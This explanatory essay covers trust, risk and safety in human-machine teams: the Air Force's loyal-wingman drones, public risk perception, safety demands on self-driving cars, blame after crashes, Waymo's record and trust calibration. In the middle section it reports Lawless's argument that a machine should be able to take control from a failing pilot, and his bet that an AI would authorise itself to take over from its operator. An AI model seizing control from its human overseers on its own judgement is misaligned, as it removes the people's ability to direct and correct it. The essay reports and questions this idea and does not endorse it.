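# Trust, Risk and Safety in Human-Machine Teams: Why Social Concerns Shape Technical Design

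## What is a human-machine team, and what is claimed about it?

A human-machine team is a group of people and partly autonomous machines whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. A partly autonomous machine can respond, within limits that people set, to some situations its designers did not program in advance. Researchers study such teams in defence, medicine, transport and manufacturing. Much of their work concerns technical problems, such as how to divide tasks between person and machine and how to test the result. Lawless (2024), in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, argued that engineers cannot deal adequately with such problems without considering what users and the public fear from the machines.

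### A pilot and an uncrewed wingman

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a crewed American fighter, directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. Anduril builds the drone for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave the drone "high-level tactical directives" and its own software carried them out, flying the manoeuvres and performing some simulated combat tasks. Such drones are commonly called "loyal wingmen", a term that *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) also uses. A wingman is a pilot who flies beside the leader of a formation and supports them.

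Under remote control, by contrast, a person does all the flying from somewhere else. The programme's other drone, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, made its first flight in August 2025 under the control of a ground station. The YFQ-44A followed two months later, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*, Anduril stressed that there was no operator "with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes. Someone monitored the aircraft and could order an action by pressing a button. General Atomics plans to reach the same arrangement and called its ground station a cautious first step. The same airframe can therefore be a remote-controlled aircraft one year and a teammate the next, depending on which decisions are made by the person and which by the aircraft.

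A tool is different again because its right action does not depend on the user's plans. For an autopilot that holds altitude, the one right action is always to hold it.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role of its own and can function interdependently with the other members. The report adds that calling a machine a teammate does not make it humanlike (a person and a dog can be a good team) or mean that people give up control. For example, when a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force stressed that a human kept oversight of the weapon's release.

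The October flight may not pass this test. The Air Force's account has directives going from pilot to drone and mentions no influence in the other direction. That fits rather well with what the National Academies call "supervisory control", in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Terms also vary in the research literature. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) ranks interaction, collaboration and teaming by how closely people and machines work together, and keeps a separate label, "human-autonomy teaming", for highly autonomous machines. The wingman is probably a borderline case, but its capabilities are growing. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that by November 2026 several of these drones had flown in formation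 under autonomy software and carried out air-combat tactics.

### Interdependence

Interdependence is the condition in which each member's best action depends on what the others do. Suppose the pilot must either attack or turn back, and the drone must either scout ahead or stay close. This invented example has four outcomes:

| | Drone scouts ahead | Drone stays close |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot attacks | The pilot fires from a distance, using what the drone sees | The pilot flies in without knowing what is there |
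| Pilot turns back | The drone is alone in front, and probably lost | Both get home with the task undone |

The pilot does better to attack if the drone scouts ahead, and to turn back if it stays close. Likewise, the drone is right to scout ahead if the pilot attacks, but not if the pilot leaves. Neither can choose its best action without knowing or predicting what the other will do.

The pilot and the drone can therefore each behave sensibly and still fail as a team. If the pilot attacks, expecting the drone to scout, while the drone stays close because its software predicts a retreat, the pilot gets the worst outcome. An inspector who examined each of them alone would find no fault in either. This is why the National Academies hold that nobody can work out a team's performance by adding up its members' performances.

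### Verification, trust and safety

Engineers verify a system by showing that it meets its written specification, and validate it by showing that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. For example, a specification might require a drone to take up a position 40 kilometres ahead of a pilot within three minutes of an order, which engineers can measure. Validation would have to show whether a drone in that position helps the pilot in a fight.

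A system can pass the first check and fail the second. The National Academies describe an experiment in which software filled one of three positions on a team controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate with its human teammates in a restricted form of natural language, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to keep asking for information, which delayed their work on targets. The people then picked up the same habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. The experiment was not a verification exercise, but if the specification had required only correct messages in the restricted language, the software would have met it and the team would have been no better off.

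Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another person or a machine. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make such trust deserved, whether or not anyone trusts the system. People sometimes trust a machine that is not trustworthy. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road late at night, away from any crossing. By Lawless's account, the car was having difficulty categorising the pedestrian, and the human operator, who may have been distracted, acted too late. An operator who looks away from the road is relying on the car, even if they would not say they trust it, and at that moment the car did not deserve that reliance. Lawless himself concludes that the car and operator were acting independently of each other, so they were hardly a team. People also make the opposite mistake and refuse a machine that would have served them well.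 Calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand, avoids both mistakes.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, and it may be higher or lower than the measured rate of harm would suggest. Engineers usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. They can use measurements to estimate how often a drone will hit another aircraft, but someone has to decide what rate is unacceptable, because measurement alone can't settle that.

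### Where the claim comes from

Lawless ran into this problem long before he wrote about machine teammates. He spent six years as a nuclear waste engineer at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, where the US government made plutonium for its weapons. *The Bomb Plant on Trial* (Bowman, 1984) reported his testimony at the trial of fifty protesters who had blocked the plant's entrances. Lawless told the court that the plant had withheld contamination reports from the public. One of them, from 1977, listed forty monitoring wells contaminated with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, some at 200,000 times the level allowed in drinking water. Outside the court he said this discovery had made him stop drinking the plant's water. Plant officials replied that he had misread the facts and that anyone could get the reports by asking for each one by name.

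CCNR, a group that campaigns on nuclear issues, says on its page *William Lawless* that Lawless lost his job after going public and that a local college hired him to teach mathematics. Paine College, in Augusta, Georgia, lists him as a professor of mathematics and social sciences. He has spent almost every summer since 1993 doing research at the US Naval Research Laboratory.

He also stayed involved with Savannah River. The SRS Citizens Advisory Board's *August 1994 Meeting Minutes* (1994) list him as a member of the board, a panel of local people that advised on the clean-up. According to Lawless (2013), in *Citizen Contributions to the Closure of High-Level Waste (HLW) Tanks*, the board asked the responsible agencies in 1996 to set criteria for closing the site's underground waste tanks. The agencies agreed, and the first two tanks closed in 1997. Closures stopped after an environmental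 group sued over how much residue the Energy Department could leave behind, and won. Congress restored the department's authority in 2004. Two more tanks closed in 2012, after several more years of argument between agencies about computer models and a further push from the board. By then, a state official described the remaining worry as a possible elevated risk 30,000 to 40,000 years in the future.

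Lawless concluded that citizens had sped up the work at Savannah River. His evidence is not very strong. He had himself written to the department urging closure, the 2012 closures met a deadline the agencies had already agreed to, and citizens had also brought the lawsuit that stopped everything. He conceded that the effect of citizen involvement was mixed across all the government's nuclear sites. But the history does show that people outside the plant helped settle what "clean enough" meant, which seemed to be a technical matter.

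### The claim of 2024

Lawless made the argument about machine teammates in a six-page conference paper, almost entirely in its abstract. It goes roughly like this:

- Advances in large language models, the software behind chatbots, have made the public and users more apprehensive about the next generation of AI in human-machine teams.
- Their anxieties are about risk, trust and safety when machines work in open environments, where problems may arise that nobody has foreseen.
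- These concerns are "major hurdles" to developing verified and validated systems in which people and machines affect each other.
- So the technical challenges "cannot be adequately addressed" unless engineers also take the social concerns into account.

The paper describes the relationship between person and machine as bidirectional, meaning that the person affects, checks or corrects the machine and the machine does the same to the person. Lawless calls this interdependence. He complains that most discussion covers what AI does to people and how to give people a say, for instance by having them approve a drone's actions, but neglects how a machine might step in when the human fails. His two examples are the copilot of a Germanwings airliner who killed himself and everyone else aboard in 2015, and the pilot who ejected from an F-35 fighter in 2023, after which it flew on unguided for another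 60 miles.

This half of the idea helps to explain why Lawless describes the social concerns as caused by "bi-directional forces". A machine with the authority to take an aircraft away from its pilot might have saved the Germanwings passengers, but a healthy pilot has reason to fear that same authority. Simpler automation, such as an altitude hold, does not raise this worry. On this reading, the anxiety grows with the machine's capability, and more engineering of the same kind will not remove it.

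Lawless holds that the technology for such teams is available today, so he does not see missing capability as the obstacle. But the paper contains no survey of public anxiety and no example of a team that failed verification or validation because of it. The key sentence begins "we believe". Most of the remaining pages summarise his entropy-based mathematical model of teams, and the claim about the public does not follow from that model.

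It is also unclear how much he is claiming. He might mean only that frightened users and voters can keep a finished machine out of service, which few people would dispute. Or he might mean that engineers cannot finish the machine properly without knowing what people need and will accept. The definitions above partly support this stronger reading, since validation refers to users' needs and safety refers to acceptable risk. They support it less well for verification, because engineers can check a drone against a written specification no matter how anxious the public is.

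The theme continued in a book, *Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems* (2025), which Lawless edited with Ranjeev Mittu and Donald Sofge of the Naval Research Laboratory and Marco Brambilla of the Politecnico di Milano. In 2019, Lawless had publicly bet Mittu, with Sofge as referee, that an AI-based system would authorise itself to take control from a human operator. In the book, "bidirectional" keeps its earlier sense, which the publisher describes as "mutual dependency". Many of the chapters are about getting AI systems to explain themselves. Others are closer to the social side of the claim, including one on certifying robots and another on using "hybrid forums", meetings where experts and laypeople work through a technical dispute together, to perceive bidirectional risks. These forums resemble a citizens' board that argues about waste tanks.

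### Users and the public

Lawless mentions the public and users together, but they are different groups. Users are the people inside the team, such as the F-22 pilot or the operator in the Uber car. The public is everyone outside it who may bear the consequences, including the pedestrian. Airline passengers are closer to the public because they have no part in flying the plane, even though they are aboard it.

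Users can affect a design directly by ignoring a machine or switching it off, and sometimes they use it before the designers have finished. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise in which operational airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled the YFQ-44A so that their experience could shape tactics and procedures early. Involving users does not always make a programme more cautious. One of the officers in charge of the programme said that an 85% solution in an operator's hands today was far better than a perfect one that never arrives, and the unit's commander said that senior leaders had accepted the level of risk.

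At Savannah River, the public influenced the work through a lawsuit, an act of Congress and an advisory board, and these changed what the engineers had to show before they could close a tank. This route is slower than switching a machine off, which the public cannot do, and a single court ruling can hold up a whole programme for years.

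## How much safety does the public demand from autonomous machines?

People generally want an autonomous machine to be safer than the human it replaces, and often much safer. Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, because people can picture riding in one and there is a long record of human crashes for comparison. Passengers can refuse to ride in a self-driving car, but pedestrians and other drivers have to share the road with it.

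### Why perceived risk departs from measured risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts by looking at what it already tolerated. He compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits, and suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

Starr's factor of 1,000 does not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the curves to his data. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he could have put that point anywhere along the benefit axis. When Otway and Cohen left it out, the involuntary curve became much steeper and crossed the voluntary one, so no single ratio separates them. They still thought that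 personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal, which gives more support to Starr's general finding that people accept more risk when it is voluntary than to his specific number.

Death statistics also can't show how dangerous people thought an activity was. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as how new the risk was and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. The answers fell into two groups. "Dread" covered risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and later studies added lack of control. "Unknown risk" covered dangers that are new, delayed, or poorly understood by science and by the people exposed to them.

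*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online in 2013 with 83 Americans, eight of whom were excluded for not reading the instructions. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed. Dread had become more influential, and it now depended more on whether a risk was voluntary and controllable. Nuclear power scored 64 for perceived risk and motor vehicles scored 50, although motor vehicles kill and injure far more people every year.

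The same participants thought that motor vehicles should be 5 to 8 times safer, but would have accepted slightly more risk in commercial aviation. Airline passengers have no control over the plane, so lack of control does not always lead people to demand more safety. These multipliers are not very reliable, though, since the participants also wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer.

Autonomous machines have several features that should produce dread:

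- A passenger in a driverless car cannot avoid a crash by skill or care.
- A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with it.
- One software fault could affect a whole fleet at once, which is more like an airliner crash than a series of separate car accidents.

Autonomous machines are also unfamiliar. The technology is new, its mistakes may not resemble human ones, and even its developers can't foresee every situation in open environments. Delayed harm is another mark of an unknown risk, but the harm from a car crash is immediate.

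### What passengers ask for

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with a total of 4,566 people. In the first, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel used a slider to set the lowest level of safety they would accept for a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car, and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Zero meant as many accidents as the average driver has, and 100 meant none. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

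The participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do, and the median answer was 66%. People who believed they drove more safely than a given safety level were much less likely to accept a car at that level, and this belief predicted acceptance better than age or gender did.

If the average driver's crash risk is 1, a car that is 30% safer than average has a risk of 0.7. Someone who believes their own risk is half the average, or 0.5, would see that car as 1.4 times riskier than driving themselves (0.7/0.5 = 1.4). For them, the car would have to be 50% safer than average to match their own driving. The median participant put their own risk at 0.34, so the same car would seem about twice as risky to them as driving themselves.

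Such a belief is not necessarily wrong. If nine drivers cause one crash each and a tenth causes eleven, the average is two, so nine of the ten have half the average risk. But most people can't be in the top quarter of drivers, where most of the 896 Americans in the second study placed themselves. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. This is much better evidence that people overrate their skill than the 66% in the first study.

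Many people also hold a machine to a higher standard than an equally good human, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the first study, this was clear only for cars at least 75% safer than average. In the second, people preferred the human at every level of safety except the lowest. That exception came from a few enthusiasts, 19 people who would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked at the very bottom. The second study's question was rather muddled, because it gave examples of percentage cuts in the risk of death and then asked for a rank among drivers.

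If people demand very safe self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, correcting that belief should lower their demands. In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly rate themselves as above-average drivers. Those participants then rated themselves lower, at about the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and demanded less safety from a human driver. But they demanded about as much from a self-driving car as the other participants did. Something about the machine itself probably matters more than the first two studies suggest.

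All of these answers were about imaginary cars, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real customers might behave quite differently.

### Four to five times as safe

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, published in *Risk Analysis*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China, whom interviewers approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Respondents didn't have to name a number themselves. They rated a series of given risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". One group rated the risks for human-driven cars and the other for self-driving cars.

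The researchers then plotted the share of people who accepted each risk against how often the harm occurred, with a separate curve for each kind of car. They used these curves to find the risk that half of the participants would accept. This was about one death a year for every 480,000 people for human driving, and about one for every 2 million for self-driving. The self-driving car therefore had to be about four times as safe.

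Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and worked out the ratios for lesser harms as well. On average, people wanted self-driving cars to be this many times as safe as human-driven ones:

| Kind of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

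The ratios are more believable than the absolute levels of accepted risk behind them. China's actual rate of road deaths was about 90 times what half of the Chinese participants said they would accept from human drivers, yet people there still drive. Neither sample was representative, and many people find very small numbers hard to judge.

Liu, Wang and Vincent also examined why people demand more safety from self-driving cars. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students trusted the car less and feared it more. In the statistical analysis, lower trust, but not fear, explained why they found the car's risk less acceptable. A study of 273 Korean students found the same for accepting the risk, but fear mattered more than trust in whether they were willing to ride.

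Another 120 Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the human-driven one. Their trust and willingness to ride were about the same as for the human driver, but they were still more afraid, at 5.4 against 3.5 on a ten-point scale. A developer could therefore meet the public's demand for safety and still have frightened passengers. The experiment did not include a car two or three times as safe, so it can't show whether a smaller improvement would have been enough.

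### Who gets the blame

When a person and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes before a crash, people tend to blame the machine less than the person, even though they demand more of machines.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the standby driver, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

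In another kind of crash, such as the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. People blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies. A human's presence seems to reduce the blame placed on the machine. The machine's average rating for blame and responsibility was about 76 when it was the only driver, but about 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it.

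The gap was much smaller, at 2.6 points, in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. An earlier, smaller study also used mock newspaper articles but found a gap of almost 11 points, so the gap probably shrank mainly because the participants were different. The human got more blame in all five studies, but the gap may be slight among the people who would sit on a jury.

Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too weakly to such crashes. If juries excuse the manufacturer because a human was also at fault, the manufacturer has less reason to improve the car. Before the 1960s, American courts blamed drivers, so carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars. It took regulation to make them design cars that protect people in a crash.

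People blamed the machine more than the human in one case, when the human was driving safely and the machine wrongly took over. Lawless wants machines to be able to take over when a pilot fails, and the makers of such a machine should expect harsh judgement if it takes over at the wrong moment.

These findings are broadly compatible with passengers' high demands, because people choosing a ride are deciding whether to give up control, while people reading about a crash are asking who should have prevented it. A human whose job was to watch the road is an obvious answer to that second question.

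### Robotaxis and public trust

By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported the company's total of 841 fewer crashes with injuries and noted that the advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

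An independent study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller advantage. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception.

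Some dispute how far these comparisons can be trusted. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that robotaxi crash data are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Researchers have to match the two carefully. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), for example, took human crashes from police reports and Waymo's from reports to the federal regulator, and matched them by vehicle type, road type and location. Drivers don't report every minor collision to the police, so an uncorrected comparison could make humans look safer than they are.

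The evidence for any single city is also limited. Waymo (2026) gave Atlanta as an example of its success. Its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles there, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2. But if such crashes happen independently, a fleet exactly as safe as the typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time (e<sup>−1.2</sup> ≈ 0.30). The 94% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag there is better evidence, because those crashes are more common.

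Whether Waymo has reached "four to five times as safe" depends on the measure. A 68% reduction makes it about 3 times as safe as human drivers, an 82% reduction about 5.6 times, and a 95% reduction 20 times. The Chinese and Korean figure referred to deaths, which are the hardest to measure because they are rare. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, an American research organisation, that a reliable comparison could take billions of miles of driving, and a stricter safety requirement multiplies the testing needed to show that a car meets it.

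Overrating one's own driving is no longer a good reason to refuse a car with this record. Based on the airbag figure, the car has 0.18 times the average driver's risk, about half the 0.34 that the median American in the first survey claimed for their own driving.

Slotkin (2026) wrote in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that strong safety data had not led to more public trust. American Automobile Association polls cited by Shariff and colleagues found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The Uber crash happened between the two polls and probably accounts for some of the rise. But the polls are eight years older than the latest crash data and were taken when very few people had tried a driverless taxi, so they are a poor guide to how many would ride in one now.

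Exposure might narrow the gap because it should make the cars more familiar, but it gives passengers no more control than they had on the first ride. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon relax and perhaps trust the car too much. But people who choose to take a robotaxi were probably less afraid to begin with, so a fairer test would survey the same residents before and after the cars arrived in their city.

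Evidence from older technologies is mixed. After decades of nuclear power, the Americans in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study still ranked it as riskier than everything else on the list except handguns, but they were comfortable with commercial aviation. Personal experience may explain the difference, since most people have been on a plane and very few have been inside a reactor, but the two technologies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

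### Worry about AI in general

Lawless linked the public's apprehension to advances in large language models. But worry about AI in general is weak evidence of how people feel about any particular machine. When pollsters ask about "AI", people may be thinking of chatbots, job losses or a future superintelligence, and someone who worries about all of these could still be willing to ride in a robotaxi. People can also answer a general question without weighing risk against benefit, which they must do when deciding whether to get into a car.

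Survey questions about a specific machine are more informative than general ones. In a 2017 Pew poll, which Shariff and colleagues cite, the main reasons people gave for being reluctant to ride in a self-driving car were lack of trust (42%) and safety (30%), while only 9% said that they enjoyed driving. To learn whether people would accept a drone or an emergency autopilot, researchers have to ask about that machine, preferably among the people who would use it or live near it.

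### Is the extra demand a mistake?

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the public holds autonomous cars to a double standard and that this costs lives. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, which led to news coverage and a call for a hearing. Yet Waymo's cars had got through more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and few of those deaths get similar attention.

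In 2017, RAND researchers Kalra and Groves, whose work Shariff and colleagues discuss, estimated that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Cars deployed early save some lives immediately and gather the data that developers need to improve them.

Some of the public's reasoning is hard to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted almost twice the chance of a bad outcome to avoid harm from something that was supposed to protect them. People may react the same way when a self-driving car advertised as a safety measure kills someone.

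But uncertainty is one good reason to ask for more than a small improvement. If a developer's best estimate is that a car is 10% safer, with a margin of error of 30 percentage points, the car could be 20% more dangerous than the average driver. The experiments told participants how safe the imaginary car was, but couldn't ensure that they believed it. The lower trust that Liu, Wang and Vincent found may be partly prejudice against machines and partly sensible doubt about the stated safety figure, and their studies can't separate the two. This doubt should shrink as the cars drive more miles. Waymo's record leaves little room for doubt about airbag crashes, but still plenty about deaths.

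The average driver may also be the wrong comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a careful driver gains little from a car that is only slightly safer than that average. British law instead compares self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers.

The San Francisco power cut can also be interpreted less charitably. The cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and during the blackout these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. This arrangement worked well on ordinary nights but jammed when many cars needed help at once. A crash rate does not measure this problem, and a city official would reasonably want to know whether a fire engine could get past the cars.

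Pedestrians do not consent to the risk from self-driving cars, however low the crash rate, whereas passengers can weigh that risk and take the bus instead. People who supervise a machine have good reason to want one that rarely makes mistakes, because if juries behave like the participants in the blame studies, supervisors may take the blame for a crash that was partly the machine's fault. They also need to be able to believe the company's account of what went wrong, which became an issue when California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, in 2023.

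The extra demand seems to be partly a mistake and partly reasonable. People's inflated view of their own driving skill and their reaction to the vaccines are errors. Better information might reduce them, though when Shariff and colleagues tried providing it, people did not become more willing to accept self-driving cars. Doubts about the data are reasonable while the data are limited. Objections about consent and liability call for decisions about where the cars may drive and who pays when one hurts someone. A developer can't answer them by making the car safer, because they don't come from errors about crash rates.

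Policymakers have to plan around this demand even if they think all of it is irrational. The cars can save the lives in the RAND estimate only if people use them, and Shariff and colleagues and Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that early crashes could put people off for years. Releasing cars as soon as they are slightly better than the average driver could therefore save fewer lives than a stricter policy.

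## How do users come to trust a machine teammate too much or too little?

Even after regulators and buyers have accepted a machine, the people who work with it must decide, sometimes many times an hour, whether to rely on it or do the job themselves. They sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little. Most research on these mistakes draws on two accounts of trust, one about trust between people who work together and the other about trust in machines.

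### How trust leads to reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) introduced the idea of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, even when the person trusting cannot monitor or control that party. In their model, trust depends on how someone judges the other party's ability, benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they keep to acceptable principles). Some people are also generally more trusting than others.

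In this model, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable. People act on it only if the risk seems small enough for the amount of trust they have. The outcome then changes how they judge the other party next time.

A pilot can judge a drone's ability from its record, but the drone has no goodwill towards the pilot and no principles. People tend to judge machines on all three qualities anyway, according to *Trust and communication in human-machine teaming* (2022), which also points out that trust in human-machine teams usually runs one way, from person to machine.

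Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. People base this trust on information about the machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Purpose plays much of the role that benevolence plays in trust between people, because it concerns the designers' intentions and whether the present use matches them.

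How much people rely on a machine depends on more than trust. People who are confident in their own skill rely on a machine less, and people with too much to do may hand over a task to a machine they don't much trust. Lee and See argued that trust matters most when a machine is too complex, or its surroundings too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely. Users of a machine teammate in an open environment are usually in that position, so they have to trust it even if they have read the manual.

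A person can trust a machine under one of these definitions but not the other. An officer might have a favourable attitude towards a drone, believing it is good at recognising targets, but still be unwilling to let it choose one because a mistake would kill someone. A researcher would record high trust after asking the officer about the drone's skill, but none after watching how the officer used it.

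### Knowing when to rely

Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is declining to use it when it would help. A driver who watches a film because the car has steered well so far is misusing it. A fighter pilot who switched off a working ground-avoidance system out of distrust would be disusing it. Lee and See acknowledged that reliance also comes in degrees. For example, a user can leave a machine on but check it every few seconds.

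Calibrated trust avoids both mistakes, but only if it is right case by case and not just on average, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that a person and a machine each label the same 100 vehicles as friendly or hostile. The machine is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. On average, the 100 cases divide like this:

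| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 |
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 |

If the person always relies on the machine, the team gets 90 right. If the person overrides it at random one time in five, the team gets 88 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80). If the person could always pick whichever answer was right, the team would get 98 and fail only in the two cases where both were wrong.

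The person and the machine disagree in 26 cases, and the machine is right in 18 of them. If the person knows only that the machine disagrees, the person has a 31% chance (8/26) of being right. Overriding the machine helps only when something about the case, such as glare on its camera, raises that chance above half.

Suppose two people each override the machine eight times. The first does so in the eight cases where the machine is wrong and they are right, and the team scores 98. The second does so in eight of the cases where the machine is right and they are wrong, and the team scores 82. Both rely on the machine equally often, so a measure of their average trust would probably show no difference. A team's failure rate depends on when its people trust the machine, and a designer who only persuades users to trust it more could raise the score no higher than 90.

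Lee and See define "resolution" as how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" as how far that trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A person who always gives 90% trust to a machine that is right 90% of the time is calibrated on average but has no resolution.

The score of 98 assumes that the person is usually right when the machine is wrong. If the person goes wrong in every case where the machine does, perhaps because fog hampers them both, no choice between them can beat 90. The National Academies cite research by Chiou and Lee (2021) for the more general point that calibration stops mattering when the two succeed and fail on the same cases, and add that calibrated trust has not always improved performance in experiments.

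The calculation also ignores the other demands on the person's attention. Relying on a machine that does a task worse than its user can make sense if the user has something more important to do, a case that the National Academies also take from Chiou and Lee. For example, a pilot who double-checks every label could get more of them right but miss an incoming missile while checking.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

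Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, described an experiment that did both. Fighter pilots flew a simulator alongside four drones and rated their trust in each drone on a seven-point scale. At the end of each flight, they had to choose one drone to attack a valuable ground target.

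A questionnaire can reach beliefs that never show in behaviour, but it has several weaknesses:

- Respondents may not mean by "trust" what the researcher means. The National Academies warn that studies built on the everyday sense of the word can lead researchers astray.
- People usually answer after the task, when they already know how it went.
- Many questionnaires treat distrust as the bottom of the trust scale, although there is evidence that the two are separate. A user might think a drone flies superbly and also suspect that an enemy has hacked it, and no single point on one scale expresses both.

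Behaviour shows what people do when something is at stake, but not why. A user may rely on a machine because they are busy, because their employer requires it or because they have no alternative. In the pilots' experiment, a pilot's choice of drone for the attack shows which of the four they preferred, but not whether they would have sent any of them if allowed to refuse. Counting how often people rely on a machine also doesn't show whether they were right to, as the scores of 98 and 82 illustrate. For that, researchers need to know whether the machine was correct in each case.

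### What raises and lowers trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock et al., 2011) pooled the results of earlier studies. Across 10 correlational studies, the average correlation between trust and the factors that might explain it was 0.26. This is fairly weak, since a factor with that correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation in trust (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Across 11 experiments, changing a factor shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, which is quite a large effect. The robot's performance and other attributes mattered most, and the surroundings mattered moderately.

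This suggests that people respond to how well a machine works, though there were few studies. A later meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues (2021), which the National Academies cite, found that an AI system's reputation also had a notable effect on trust. Through reputation, what the public hears about a machine can affect the people who use it. A technician who has never touched a robot may already have heard that it injured someone at another factory, and will start work trusting it less than its record justifies, or perhaps with more caution than its designers planned for.

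Trust also changes with experience. Failures affect it more than successes do, and it can take time to recover after a failure. When highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, one high and one low, and their general readiness to trust does not explain well which cluster they end up in. The National Academies therefore want models of how trust changes over time, because lists of factors explain little about those changes.

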